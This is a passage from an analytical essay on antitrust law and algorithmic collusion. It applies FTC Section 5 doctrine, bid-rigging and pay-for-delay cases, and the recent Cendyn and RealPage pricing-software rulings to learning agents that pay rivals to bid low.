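The judges also did not believe that the practices had done much harm. Nalco sold more than 80% of its output at a discount, and PPG more than a third. Ethyl and Du Pont competed by offering free equipment and other services. One judge would have decided the case on this ground alone and left the reach of Section 5 undecided. He thought a somewhat vague standard was more acceptable under Section 5 than elsewhere because violators face no prison terms or triple damages.

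Experimental evidence was less favorable to the companies. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott built a laboratory market modeled on the industry and found that prices were higher with the disputed practices than without them. This suggests that Salop's mechanism can work with real people, but the experiment could not show how the practices had affected the actual market, where the secret discounts continued.

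### Unaccepted invitations and Section 5 today

Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't cover a failed attempt to collude. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of Braniff and suggested that they both raise fares by 20%. Braniff's head was recording the call and did not agree, so there was no conspiracy. The Justice Department sued for attempted monopolization instead, and an appeals court let the case proceed in 1984. That theory works only when the two firms together would be close to controlling a market.

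The FTC uses Section 5 to fill this gap. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, one of two companies that produced the coupon booklets in American newspapers. On a conference call with stock analysts, Valassis's chief executive had described in detail how the company would raise prices if its rival stopped competing for Valassis's customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. Other companies accused of inviting collusion have generally settled too, so no appeals court has ruled on whether Section 5 covers such invitations.

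In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Mazumdar urges the FTC to revive price-fixing cases that rely on Section 5 alone, for use against pricing software. The agency largely stopped bringing such cases, according to Mazumdar, after several court defeats around the time of *Ethyl*. A 2015 policy statement made this caution official. The FTC (2021) withdrew that statement and in November 2022 adopted a much broader one, declaring that it would use its "full statutory authority". The new statement's examples of unfair methods include invitations to collude and practices that facilitate tacit coordination.

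The 2022 statement remained in effect after the change of administration. In April 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* described it as "still in effect" and criticized its criteria as vague. Mark Meador, a current commissioner, wants the agency to use its standalone Section 5 authority more, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* (2026). Law360's *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement*, written by lawyers, advised businesses to prepare for scrutiny of conduct beyond traditional antitrust violations, particularly in essential goods, technology and labor markets.

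A 2024 Supreme Court decision freed judges from having to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a policy statement carries less weight in court than it once might have. In June 2026, the Court also ended FTC commissioners' independence from the president, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* explains, so a new administration could reverse the agency's policy quickly.

In August 2026 the FTC settled with Zillow and Redfin over a $100 million payment for Redfin to leave a market for rental listings. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026), the agency alleged a violation of Section 1 as well as Section 5, so the case did not test whether Section 5 reaches a payment between rivals without an agreement.

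### The bond and the reward

The bond M is the payment between agents most like Salop's penalty. It is the large sum that the stronger bidder's agent owes in the second-price auction if it bids anything other than 1. In both cases a firm sets a penalty for itself and then avoids paying it.

But Salop's penalty keeps a firm from undercutting, whereas the bond keeps a bidder from becoming less aggressive, so its rival can't expect to win at a low price. The bond is more like another practice in Salop's paper, in which an established firm promises its customers to match any newcomer's price. The promise commits the firm to a price war it might otherwise avoid, so the newcomer stays away.

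The bond alone would do the auctioneer little harm, because the losing bids would still set a price above zero. The revenue disappears only when the stronger bidder also rewards its rival for bidding zero, so a regulator would have to judge the bond and the reward together. The FTC tried to judge practices in combination in *Ethyl*, and the Second Circuit was not persuaded, but each practice in that case had an innocent explanation.

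A bidder that pays a competitor for a bid of zero changes what that competitor earns from competing. This goes further than anything the additive makers did. Ethyl and Du Pont changed the terms they offered their own customers. They gave competitors nothing, and any effect on rivals was indirect.

In Salop's example, it matters who receives the penalty. If the undercutting firm paid a penalty of 50 to its rival instead of to an outsider, the firm that raised its price first would make 40 rather than −10 while it waited. With any penalty above 80, it would make more than 70, so the high price would be the better choice whatever its rival did. A penalty paid to an outsider can't achieve this, however large, because the undercut firm receives none of it.

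This difference could determine whether learning agents leave the low price. Salop's firms leave it because they foresee how their rivals will respond, but a no-regret agent doesn't look ahead. Two such agents that had settled on the low price could stay there under his original penalty, since either one would lose by raising its price alone. Payments to the rival can remove that obstacle, as they did when the two sellers paid each other $2.10 a day.

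### Applying the *Ethyl* test to payments

In the first-price auction, the stronger bidder pays its rival 0.25 for every bid of zero, and the rival pays nothing. The FTC would ask the payer for an independent legitimate business reason for the payments. Ethyl could say that its customers had wanted its pricing terms and that it had adopted them when it had no rivals. The payer can make neither argument, because the auctioneer gets nothing in return for its lost revenue and a bidder without rivals would have nobody to pay.

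Wanting to buy advertising more cheaply is a weak defense for the payer, because the saving comes entirely from its rival's restraint, as it does in a bidding ring. A better defense might be that the rival provided something useful in return, as when a hotel pays a competitor to take its overflow guests or a firm pays for market research. That is hard to believe if the rival is paid only when it bids zero.

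Reciprocal payments are even harder to justify. The two sellers' daily payments cancel out, so they make business sense only because they raise prices. The Second Circuit compared its test to the search for plus factors under Section 1, which suggests the same evidence could also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

Purpose is easy to infer if an employee wrote the payment policy, but much harder if the software learned to make the payments, as Yang and colleagues' agents did. The other part of the *Ethyl* test is then more useful, because the FTC could point to the lack of a legitimate reason without proving intent.

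The firm that receives the money may have adopted no practice at all, apart from using software that responds to profits, which it has an obvious reason to do. But the FTC need not proceed against both firms. In *Ethyl*, its order covered only two of the four producers. If the FTC stopped the stronger bidder from paying, the weaker bidder's agent would lose its financial incentive to keep bidding zero.

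In *Ethyl*, the Second Circuit required more than independence. It stressed that each producer had acted independently *and* for legitimate reasons, and wrote that the FTC's argument "might have some merit" if the producers had been unable to give such a reason. A defendant would argue that *Ethyl* protects the payments because every user in the payment model chooses its policy alone. The users do choose alone, but paying a rival to hold back has no evident legitimate reason.

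The court said only "might", though, and did not have to decide the point. The FTC would also need evidence from the market, because a theorem or a simulation would not be enough. In *Ethyl* it had evidence of high profits and uniform list prices, but the discounts undermined its case. With payments between agents, it could compare bids or prices before and after the payments began, which is better evidence than it had against the additive makers.

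The FTC could also treat a payment as an invitation to collude. Payments that arrive after every high price, and only then, convey much the same proposal as Crandall's telephone call. Under this theory the payer could be liable even if the rival's agent never responded. It is unclear whether a firm can invite a program to collude when no person at the rival knows of the offer. But if the concern is that the invitation might succeed, paying a learning agent is more dangerous than approaching an executive who can refuse or call a lawyer, because the agent will tend to do whatever pays best.

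If the FTC won, a court could write a workable order that barred the firm from paying competitors amounts that depend on their prices or bids. The firm could still watch its rivals and respond to them, so Turner's objection would not arise. The order would also have to cover payments disguised as purchases.

Such an order would not compensate the auctioneer for revenue it had already lost, or drivers for what they had overpaid for petrol. The auctioneer and the drivers cannot sue under Section 5. To recover triple damages under Section 1, they would have to prove that the payments were part of an agreement.

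## Payments between competitors

The law on paying competitors to hold back is a closer guide to payments between agents than the information-exchange cases or *Ethyl*, in which no firm made such a payment. Many of the cases on these payments concern bidding rings, whose members need a way to share what they save.

### A second auction

A bidding ring has to decide which member gets the item and how much to pay the others for staying out of the auction. It often decides both through a private auction among its members, called a knockout.

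Investors in Contra Costa County, California, held knockouts between 2008 and 2011. When a homeowner there stopped paying the mortgage, the bank sold the house at a public auction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of Appellee United States of America* (2018), investors who wanted the same house agreed not to bid against each other, using signs or stock phrases just before or during the sale. After one of them bought the house, the group held its own auction, which they called a round. Each investor in turn offered an amount on top of the public price or dropped out. The last one left took the house and paid the others the amount he had bid.

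In October 2010, an investor named Wesley Barta bought a house at the public auction for $343,900, against only one other bidder. Eight people then took part in the round, which Barta won with a bid of $19,800. Thomas Joyce, one of the highest losing bidders, received a check for $5,290. If the eight had competed in public, much of the $19,800 would have gone to the bank, other lenders or the former owner.

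A jury convicted Thomas Joyce of rigging bids, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. On appeal, he argued that the scheme had involved only a few people in a narrow set of auctions and had no demonstrable effect on house prices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *United States of America v. Thomas Joyce* (2018) that bid rigging is a form of price fixing and therefore illegal per se, so the jury did not need to hear about its effects. The Ninth Circuit (2019) cited this ruling in a related foreclosure case.

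One witness described paying Joyce, over another house, "for not bidding at the public auction and for losing the round". The first-price auction between agents has no round, but the weaker bidder's agent is also, in effect, paid for not bidding, because it collects 0.25 whenever it bids zero.

### What a ring gains from money

A ring can operate without payments if its members take turns. In a 1992 article, *Bidding Rings*, Preston McAfee and John McMillan showed that, under standard assumptions, a ring without payments can do no better than choose a winner more or less at random from the members who want the item. Asking who wants it most is useless, because every member would claim to. If the members can pay each other, a knockout identifies the member who values the item most, because a dealer who exaggerates risks overpaying.

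Suppose two dealers are the only bidders for an item, there is no minimum price, and each dealer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If they compete, the dealer with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. On average, the seller gets $33 and the dealers together make $33. If they instead toss a coin and the loser stays away, the winner pays nothing and the dealers together make $50 on average. With a knockout, the item always goes to the dealer with the higher value, so together they make $67 on average and the seller again gets nothing.

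The size of the payment follows from the dealers' incentives. Let values run from 0 to 1, and suppose the winner of a sealed knockout pays its bid to the loser. If a dealer with value v bids as though its value were z, its expected profit is

z(v − b(z)) + ∫ b(y) dy, with the integral running from z to 1,

where b is the bidding rule both dealers use. The first term is the profit from winning and the second is the money received for losing. Bidding honestly is best only if v = 2b(v) + v·b′(v), which gives b(v) = v/3. Dealers with values of $90 and $60 would therefore bid $30 and $20. The first would pay the second $30 and keep $60, whereas in open competition it would have made $30 and the second nothing.

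The seller gets nothing from either ring. Money only makes the ring better at giving the item to the member who wants it most.

Payments matter even more when one bidder is always stronger. The next table compares four arrangements for bidders with fixed values of 1 and 0.5.

| Average per round | Stronger bidder | Weaker bidder | Auctioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| They take turns and pay nothing for the item | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
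| The stronger always wins and pays the weaker 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agents in a first-price auction, with 0.25 for a bid of zero | 0.56 | 0.25 | about 0.10 |

The stronger bidder gains nothing by taking turns, so it has no reason to join a ring that shares the item equally without payments. Both bidders gain from the ring if they can pay each other.

The agents do worse than the ring because the weaker bidder's agent has made no promise and still wins some rounds. Human rings have a similar weakness. *Bidder collusion*, a theoretical study, finds that a ring's profits in first-price auctions fall if members can secretly bid through someone else. Secret bidding makes no difference in second-price auctions, because the ring's strongest member can bid high enough to deter cheats and still pay a low price. The agents' results follow the same pattern, as revenue falls to zero only in the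 second-price auction.

### The stamp dealers

Economists rarely see a bidding ring's accounts, but *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses records that New York's attorney general obtained from a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers. The ring lasted at least 15 years, until a dealer outside it alerted the authorities in 1997. The records cover more than 1,700 knockout auctions over about a year.

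Members of the ring sent their knockout bids to a New York taxi driver, whom the ring paid $30 an hour. He worked out who had won each lot and usually arranged the bidding at the public auction, where the ring bid no higher than the winner's knockout bid. The members settled up every quarter.

For one lot at Sotheby's in June 1997, four ring members bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 in the knockout. The ring bought the lot for $6,750, and it went to the member who had bid $9,000. The member who bid $5,100 received nothing because the public price had passed its limit. The other two were paid because they could have pushed the price higher. Both would still have been bidding between $6,750 and $7,500, so the winner kept half of that $750 saving and they split the other half, at $187.50 each. Only the $8,000 bidder would have remained between $7,500 and $8,000, so it also received half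 of that $500, or $250. The winner paid out $625 in all.

Because a larger losing bid earned a larger payment, members exaggerated. Asker estimates that a typical dealer who valued a lot at $800 would bid $877 in the knockout. The driver then used the winning bid as his limit, so the ring sometimes paid more than a lot was worth to any of its members. *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* describes a scheme, proposed by Graham and Marshall in 1987, that avoids rewarding exaggeration by paying every member a fixed sum in advance. But someone at the center of that ring has to cover the difference whenever the gains are smaller than the payments.

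The exaggeration limited the harm to sellers. Asker could estimate the harm reliably only for lots on which exactly two members had bid in the knockout. Sellers lost money on 27% of the lots that the ring won, and on those the price was 17% lower on average. For most of the rest, a bidder outside the ring would have set the same price. Sellers may have gained on as many as 19% of the ring's purchases. Rival collectors and dealers lost lots they should have won or paid inflated prices, and they suffered about as much as the sellers.

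Payments also attract people who don't want the item. In its early years the stamp ring expelled a dealer whom the others suspected of wanting only the money, and a later member said he took part for the payments rather than for cheap stamps. A firm that paid every rival to bid zero would have the same problem, because a company with no use for an advertising slot could also bid zero and collect the payment.

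Asker's estimates suggest that an auctioneer's loss from payments between agents will depend heavily on who else is bidding. They do not help a defendant in an American court, where Joyce was not allowed to show the jury such evidence.

### The pipe makers' bonus

Sellers can run a ring too. In December 1894, six makers of cast-iron pipe in the South and Midwest agreed to pay a "bonus", usually between $1 and $4, into a common fund for every ton they shipped to certain states. They divided the fund by a formula based on each factory's capacity. Their minutes, included in the record of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States* (1899), show that the bonus raised prices as they had hoped only in a few cities that they had reserved for particular members. They were still free to undercut each other everywhere else.

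In June 1895 they therefore began to hold an auction pool, as it is called in the record. A committee fixed the price for each contract, and the members bid for the right to supply it by offering a bonus. The member that offered the largest bonus won, and the others quoted the customer higher prices so that the winner would get the contract. On one order for Omaha, the committee set a price of $23.40 a ton, and the winner offered a bonus of $8.

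St. Louis was one of the reserved cities. When it asked for bids on 2,800 tons of pipe in 1896, the members had already chosen the supplier, the price of $24 a ton and a bonus of $6.50. The chosen firm wrote to the others that it would need "two outside bidders", and two of them bid slightly more than $24. The Chattanooga company could have delivered the same pipe at a profit for $17 or $18. The city overpaid by $6 or $7 a ton, and most of that went into the fund.

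The Chattanooga company explained its policy in a letter to its representative on the committee. He was to bid as low as $14.25 a ton at the factory for one common size. If the others pushed the bonus too high for that, he should let them have the job, since "it will be more money to us to take the bonus". The company calculated that even if it did no business in the bonus states, the fund might pay it $3.50 to $5 a ton on its entire 40,000-ton allotment, or $140,000 to $200,000 a year. A learning agent also compares the profit from doing a job with the bonus from letting a competitor have it, but doesn't record its reasoning in a letter.

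The companies told the court that the bonus was a burden meant to curb "the natural disposition of each member to get all the business possible". With this defense, they nearly admitted that the bonus was meant to reduce competition. The Supreme Court found an illegal restraint of trade but narrowed the lower court's order to exclude sales within a single state.

A federal appeals court observed in an 1890s opinion in the Federal Reporter that courts had long refused to enforce pools in which competing carriers divided their earnings. Independent carriers had to offer good service at low rates to win customers, but under a pool "this incentive to exertion is withdrawn".

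A later economic theory explains why a cartel would want members that exceed their sales quotas to pay those that fall short. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied firms that cannot see each other's prices or sales. Suppose two suppliers have agreed to sell 900 tons each at a margin of $40 a ton, but one sells 1,000 and the other sells 800. The first may have given secret discounts or may just have been lucky. A price war would hurt both. If the first instead pays the second $40 for each ton it sold above its quota, it hands over $4,000, the most it could have earned on the extra sales. It then has no reason to give discounts, and the second has no reason to abandon the cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz derived conditions under which firms would report their sales truthfully and make payments based on those reports, and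 found that the resulting arrangement resembled the practices of actual cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins.

The same rule would work on a learning agent. If the agent lost its whole margin on every sale above a quota, price cuts would stop being profitable for it, even if it never saw a rival's price. The firms would have to exchange sales figures to run the scheme, so a plaintiff could also challenge it as an information exchange.

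### Paying a rival to stay out

Some firms pay a competitor to leave a market or stay out of it. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) sold courses that prepared aspiring lawyers for Georgia's bar examination, and they competed hard from 1977 to 1979. In 1980, HBJ agreed to leave Georgia, BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ elsewhere, and BRG received an exclusive license to use HBJ's materials and its brand name, Bar/Bri. In return, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, BRG would pay HBJ $100 for each student and 40% of revenue above $350. BRG immediately raised its price from $150 to more than $400.

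If the 40% applied to each student's fee, HBJ received $120 for each student who paid $400, and BRG kept $280, nearly twice its old price.

In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had found no price fixing because the contract did not specify what BRG should charge. In a short unsigned opinion, issued without oral argument, the Court held the agreement "unlawful on its face", citing the revenue-sharing formula and the price increase that immediately followed. It added that rivals may not divide territories, even ones where they had never competed.

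Under *Palmer*, a payment can be part of a price-fixing agreement even if the parties never discuss a price. This rules out one defense that users of agents might raise, that their payment policy named no price for both firms to charge. Payment policies rarely name one, and the payment in the first-price auction leaves both agents free to vary their bids.

The Supreme Court was more cautious about a payment that settled a patent lawsuit. Solvay held a patent on its brand-name drug AndroGel. Several makers of generic drugs planned cheaper versions, and those that Solvay sued said the patent was invalid or did not cover their products. In 2006 they all settled. The generic makers agreed to stay out of the market for several years, with Actavis waiting until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to one of them, $60 million to another, and an estimated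 $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The FTC alleged that these services had little value and that Solvay was sharing its monopoly profits with the firms that threatened them.

If Solvay's patent was valid, Solvay was already entitled to keep competitors out, so its payment may have bought it nothing new. But nobody knew whether the patent was valid. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) imagined a patent with ten years left that brought its owner an extra $50 million a year. If the owner lost in court, most of that $500 million would go to consumers through lower prices, but if it paid its challenger to give up, the two firms could divide the money.

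The majority let the FTC's lawsuit proceed but required it to prove its case under the rule of reason. Such a payment might have an innocent explanation, like the legal fees both sides would save or a fair price for real services. Suppose a drug company pays a challenger $100 million, avoids $10 million in legal fees and receives marketing help worth $15 million. The most likely explanation for the remaining $75 million is that the company doubts its patent and is paying to avoid competition. A court can reach that conclusion from the size of the payment without deciding whether the patent is valid.

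Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that a company may pay a competitor to respect its patent, and that ordinary antitrust analysis should apply only if the settlement goes beyond what the patent allows. This argument would not help the user of a bidding agent, who holds no patent on the auction.

The majority's subtraction is easy to apply to bidding agents. If a bidder pays 0.25 for a bid of zero and receives no services, the entire 0.25 is unexplained. The size of a payment is a less reliable guide. Solvay had to offer a lot because the generic makers were giving up a chance of large profits, but the weaker bidder in the second-price auction gives up nothing and accepts 0.01, which is enough to reduce the auctioneer's revenue to zero. *Why a ‘Large and Unjustified’ Payment Threshold is Not Consistent with Actavis* criticizes trial courts that have required a payment to be large and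 unjustified before they would apply the rule of reason. A court that used this threshold for agents could miss the payments that do the most damage.

### Lawful payments between rivals

Competitors often pay each other for ordinary reasons. A builder wins a contract and hires a losing bidder to lay the foundations. Petrol stations buy fuel from a refiner that runs competing stations. A manufacturer pays to use a rival's patent, and a bank buys market data from another bank. Antitrust law generally allows such payments, which differ from collusive ones mainly in the event that makes the money due.

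One can ask of any payment whether the recipient would still have earned it while competing as hard as it could. The builder's subcontractor is paid for finishing the foundations, and it keeps that money even if it bids against the builder the following week. Joyce was paid because he had not bid for the house in public. If he had, he would have had no place in the round and received no check.

Asking only that question would miss the bonus that a pipe maker owed the fund when it won a job, since the fund didn't just pay members who stood aside. Quota payments work the same way. It is better to ask whether the amount depends on how hard either firm competes, whichever one pays.

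A payment's effect on incentives is not enough to make it illegal. If every payment that softened competition were illegal, rivals could hardly trade with each other. Suppose the owner of one petrol station also supplies the station across the road and makes 20 cents on each gallon. Every driver she wins from that station costs her 20 cents a gallon in lost wholesale profit, so she has slightly less reason to cut her retail price. But the other station gets fuel for its money, and it pays the same for each gallon whatever she charges drivers.

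A payment can be lawful even when it buys a promise not to compete. A baker who sells her shop can usually promise not to open another one next door, and the buyer pays more because of that promise. William Howard Taft's Sixth Circuit opinion in the pipe case, *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co* (1898), explains that a restraint can be valid if it is ancillary, meaning that it serves a larger lawful deal and goes no further than the deal requires. The baker's promise serves the sale by protecting the business the buyer has just bought, whereas the pipe makers' bonus served no larger deal.

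So a payment is suspect if it depends on one of the firms competing less and no genuine purchase accounts for that condition.

| Payment | When the payer owes it | What the payer gets besides less competition |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe makers' bonus | It wins a job | Nothing |
| Payoff in *Joyce* | A ring member stands down and loses the round | Nothing |
| BRG's fee to HBJ | It enrolls a student, after HBJ has promised to leave Georgia | Course materials and a brand name |
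| Solvay's payments, as the FTC alleged | The generic makers stay out | Services of little value |
| Subcontract | The rival does the work | The work |
| Wholesale fuel | The rival delivers the fuel | The fuel |
| Agent's payment of 0.25 | The rival bids zero | Nothing |
| Agent's payment of 2.10 | The rival charges a high price | Nothing |
| Bond in the second-price auction | Its own agent bids anything but 1 | Nothing |

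The bond is the hardest of the agents' payments to classify. On its own it rewards neither firm for competing less, so it fails the test only in combination with the payment of 0.01 for a bid of zero. Jackson and Wilkie's promise to hand over half the monopoly profit after undercutting a rival is easier to classify. The promisor owes the money only if it competes, and the promise would fail the test even if no money were ever paid.

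A firm that pays a rival for a real product or service may also be paying for something else. BRG received course materials, but the Supreme Court still condemned the arrangement. A winning bidder can reward a loser with an overpriced subcontract, and an agent can buy a worthless market report from a rival on days when the rival's prices are high. In such cases a court can, as in *Actavis*, subtract from the payment what a non-rival would have charged for the work or the report.

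Small changes in a license's terms or circumstances can make the payments under it unlawful. The majority in *Actavis* noted that in 1931 the Supreme Court had allowed oil companies to license patents to each other and share the royalties, while warning that the result would differ if they dominated the industry and restricted supply. In 1948 the Court struck down an arrangement in which patent owners legitimately licensed each other but also required licensees to charge prices that the owners had set together.

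Investigators may find it easier to prove that a payment depended on the rival's bid when the bidders are software than when they are people. In the Bay Area foreclosure cases, investigators relied on an undercover FBI recording, Joyce's notebook and the sheets on which the investors had tallied each round. A software agent's code may contain an explicit rule to pay 0.25 when the rival bids zero. Even if the agent learned to pay without a written rule, a transfer that arrived after nearly every bid of zero and almost never after a positive bid would be hard to explain as a purchase.

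### People had already agreed

In all these cases, people had made an agreement that a court could identify without relying on the payments. The pipe makers voted on their agreement and recorded it in minutes. BRG and HBJ signed a contract, and Solvay and the generic makers signed settlements. Asker doesn't mention a written constitution for the stamp dealers, but they had rules, a paid agent and quarterly accounts.

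The order of events mattered even in Joyce's group, which was the most informal. The investors first agreed not to bid, and the money came later. A witness testified that only people who had belonged to the group before the public auction ended could join a round. Joyce never contested that he had rigged bids, and his appeal brief called the scheme a "bid rigging agreement".

The payments in these cases carried out an agreement or helped to prove that one existed, and the courts learned a good deal from them about what the parties had agreed to do. None of the courts had to decide whether a payment could create an agreement between firms whose employees had never communicated.

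The agents' payments reverse that order. In the second-price auction that Kolumbus and colleagues analyze, the stronger bidder's user chooses a payment policy alone, and every other user does best by paying nothing. Those users need not sign or vote on anything, or even know about the offer. Their agents bid zero because zero bids have earned them the most. A prosecutor could point to low bids and payments for making them, as in *Joyce*, but would still need to show that the other firms had accepted the offer, perhaps by keeping the money.

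## Shared pricing software in court

Hotel guests and renters in the United States have sued competing firms for setting prices with software from the same vendor. The plaintiffs argue that firms can fix prices by delegating pricing to a program. These cases are therefore the closest American courts have come to judging coordination by agents, although none involves a payment between rivals.

### The hub, the spokes and the rim

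Lawyers picture such an arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, each customer's contract with the vendor as a spoke, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. The whole wheel is called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The Third Circuit explains in *Cornish-Adebiyi* that plaintiffs must show an agreement among the customers for the per se rule to apply.

Without an agreement among the competitors, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, which are an ordinary part of business. Suppose three competing hotels buy the same pricing software. If each would have bought it regardless of what the others did, because it forecasts demand better than a clerk can, the hotels have not agreed to anything among themselves. But if the vendor tells all three that the software will keep room rates up as long as everyone follows it, and each signs because it expects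 the other two to follow, they have something close to a common plan, even though no hotel has spoken to another.

Better software does not always help sellers coordinate. The Third Circuit cites a 2019 paper by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that more accurate forecasts make a firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers seem willing to pay a lot.

### Las Vegas

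Two federal appeals courts have ruled on software from the same vendor, Cendyn. Guests of casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip brought the earlier case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which a trial judge in Nevada dismissed in 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, reports that the guests abandoned their hub-and-spoke theory on appeal and argued only that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade.

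The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025. It regarded the licenses as ordinary sales contracts that left each hotel free to set its own rates. The guests had not alleged that the hotels had to accept the software's recommendations, or that the software used one hotel's confidential information to advise another. The court said its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared confidential information among its customers.

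The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts a class of agreements from the rule of reason. A license is an agreement between separate firms, so the guests had already met the Section 1 requirement of an agreement, which defeats most plaintiffs. But they still had to show that something in the licenses restrained trade, and a hotel that buys advice it may ignore gives up little of its freedom to set prices.

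According to Law360, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on April 20, 2026. The Supreme Court's decision not to review the case doesn't set a precedent.

### Atlantic City

The guests who sued over casino-hotels in Atlantic City kept the hub-and-spoke theory. A trial judge in New Jersey dismissed their complaint in September 2024 because the judge found no rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves, only hotels that had each bought the same product. The Third Circuit reinstated the complaint on July 29, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing past the dismissal stage.

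At this stage judges assume that the facts in a complaint are true and ask whether they plausibly amount to a violation. The guests alleged that each hotel connected Cendyn's software, called Rainmaker, to its booking system, which sent Cendyn nonpublic data on the hotel's current prices and occupancy around the clock. They said the software analyzed this data along with the same data from competing hotels, calculated an "optimal" rate several times a day and automatically loaded that rate into the hotel's system.

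The hotels could change the recommended rate, but the guests alleged that Cendyn discouraged it. A change required a special override, reserved for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it used one. The hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time.

Rates then went up while more rooms stood empty. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell 8% and their room revenue rose 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern. It opened only in 2018, its rates showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. A new competitor might explain why the other hotels had more empty rooms, but it would hardly explain why they raised their rates.

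The judges thought this behavior especially odd for casinos, which make most of their money from gambling and have usually offered cheap rooms to attract gamblers. A hypothetical hotel can fill 800 rooms at $120 or 900 rooms at $100. Its room revenue is $96,000 at the higher rate and $90,000 at the lower, so a hotel without a casino would charge $120. If each occupied room also brings in $100 from the casino, total revenue is $176,000 at the higher rate and $180,000 at the lower, so the hotel should charge the lower rate.

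The Third Circuit's own earlier cases offer an explanation for the hotels not cutting their rates to fill empty rooms, although the court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. If the invented hotel's rivals matched its cut at once, it might fill only 820 rooms and make $164,000, less than before. A hotel that expects this will leave its rate alone without any agreement, just as the two petrol station owners did. The empty rooms are therefore weaker evidence than the judges thought, and the case for a rim agreement among the hotels depends mostly on the data and on what the hotels knew.

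The complaint alleged that each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on its competitors' private data, and that those competitors understood the same about their own rates. It also alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, it would generate significantly higher prices for each of them than they could reach independently. A Cendyn executive had allegedly urged hotels in public to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition. From these allegations, the judges inferred that each hotel could have committed itself to following the software's rates, confident that the others would not undercut it.

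The hotels replied that adopting the software at different times over fourteen years did not look like acting together. The Third Circuit answered that the guests were complaining about the hotels' continuing use of the software, not when each hotel bought it. Software that learns from new data might also become a means of collusion only after enough competitors have adopted it.

It also did not matter that the hotels could override a rate, because firms fix a price when they agree on it, even if they do not always stick to it. The judges accepted, though, that a claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. The judges also declined to make the guests explain how the program combined the data, since outsiders could not know this before seeing Cendyn's internal documents.

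The judges said in a footnote that the software "crosses the line" if it plausibly facilitates an agreement among some of its customers, whether it is called a hub, a facilitating practice, an intermediary or a conduit. Plaintiffs therefore don't have to argue over which label applies, but their case still requires an agreement among customers.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas would also be breaking the law. The Third Circuit took the concern seriously but found the comparison too simple. Stations with identical spreadsheets do not send one another private data, and none can be confident that the others will not undercut its price.

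The judges decided only that the complaint was plausible. They said they were drawing no conclusions about how the software works and that the guests would face a higher burden later. The guests have yet to prove even the 90% figure, which they attribute to Cendyn, a vendor with an obvious reason to boast about how closely customers follow its advice. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a rehearing or a Supreme Court petition.

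### Do the two rulings conflict?

| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* |
|---|---|---|
| Theory on appeal | The licenses with Cendyn together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through the software |
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that the software used it | Allegedly shared through the software and used for every hotel's rates |
| Recommended rates | No allegation that hotels had to accept them | Allegedly accepted 90% of the time, with overrides restricted |
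| Result | Claim failed | Claim may proceed |

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describe a split between the courts in nearly identical cases. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter consider the rulings "largely reconcilable", and the table supports that view. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another, because the guests had dropped that claim. It also named the missing fact that might have changed its ruling, and the Atlantic City guests alleged that fact.

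### Rents

The federal government's main case against shared pricing software is against RealPage, whose software recommends a daily price for each vacant apartment. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. One of them, Willow Bridge, manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the landlords gave RealPage private data on rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and the software used each landlord's data to recommend prices to that landlord's competitors.

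The department brought two claims under Section 1. The first, like the frozen potato buyers' claim, was that the landlords had unlawfully shared information. The second was that each landlord had agreed *with RealPage* to align its prices with those of other landlords by using the product as designed. This second claim relies on each landlord's agreement with RealPage (the spokes) and does not require an agreement among the landlords. It resembles the argument that failed in *Gibson*. The important difference is that these landlords had allegedly agreed to hand over their data and to accept software built on other landlords' data.

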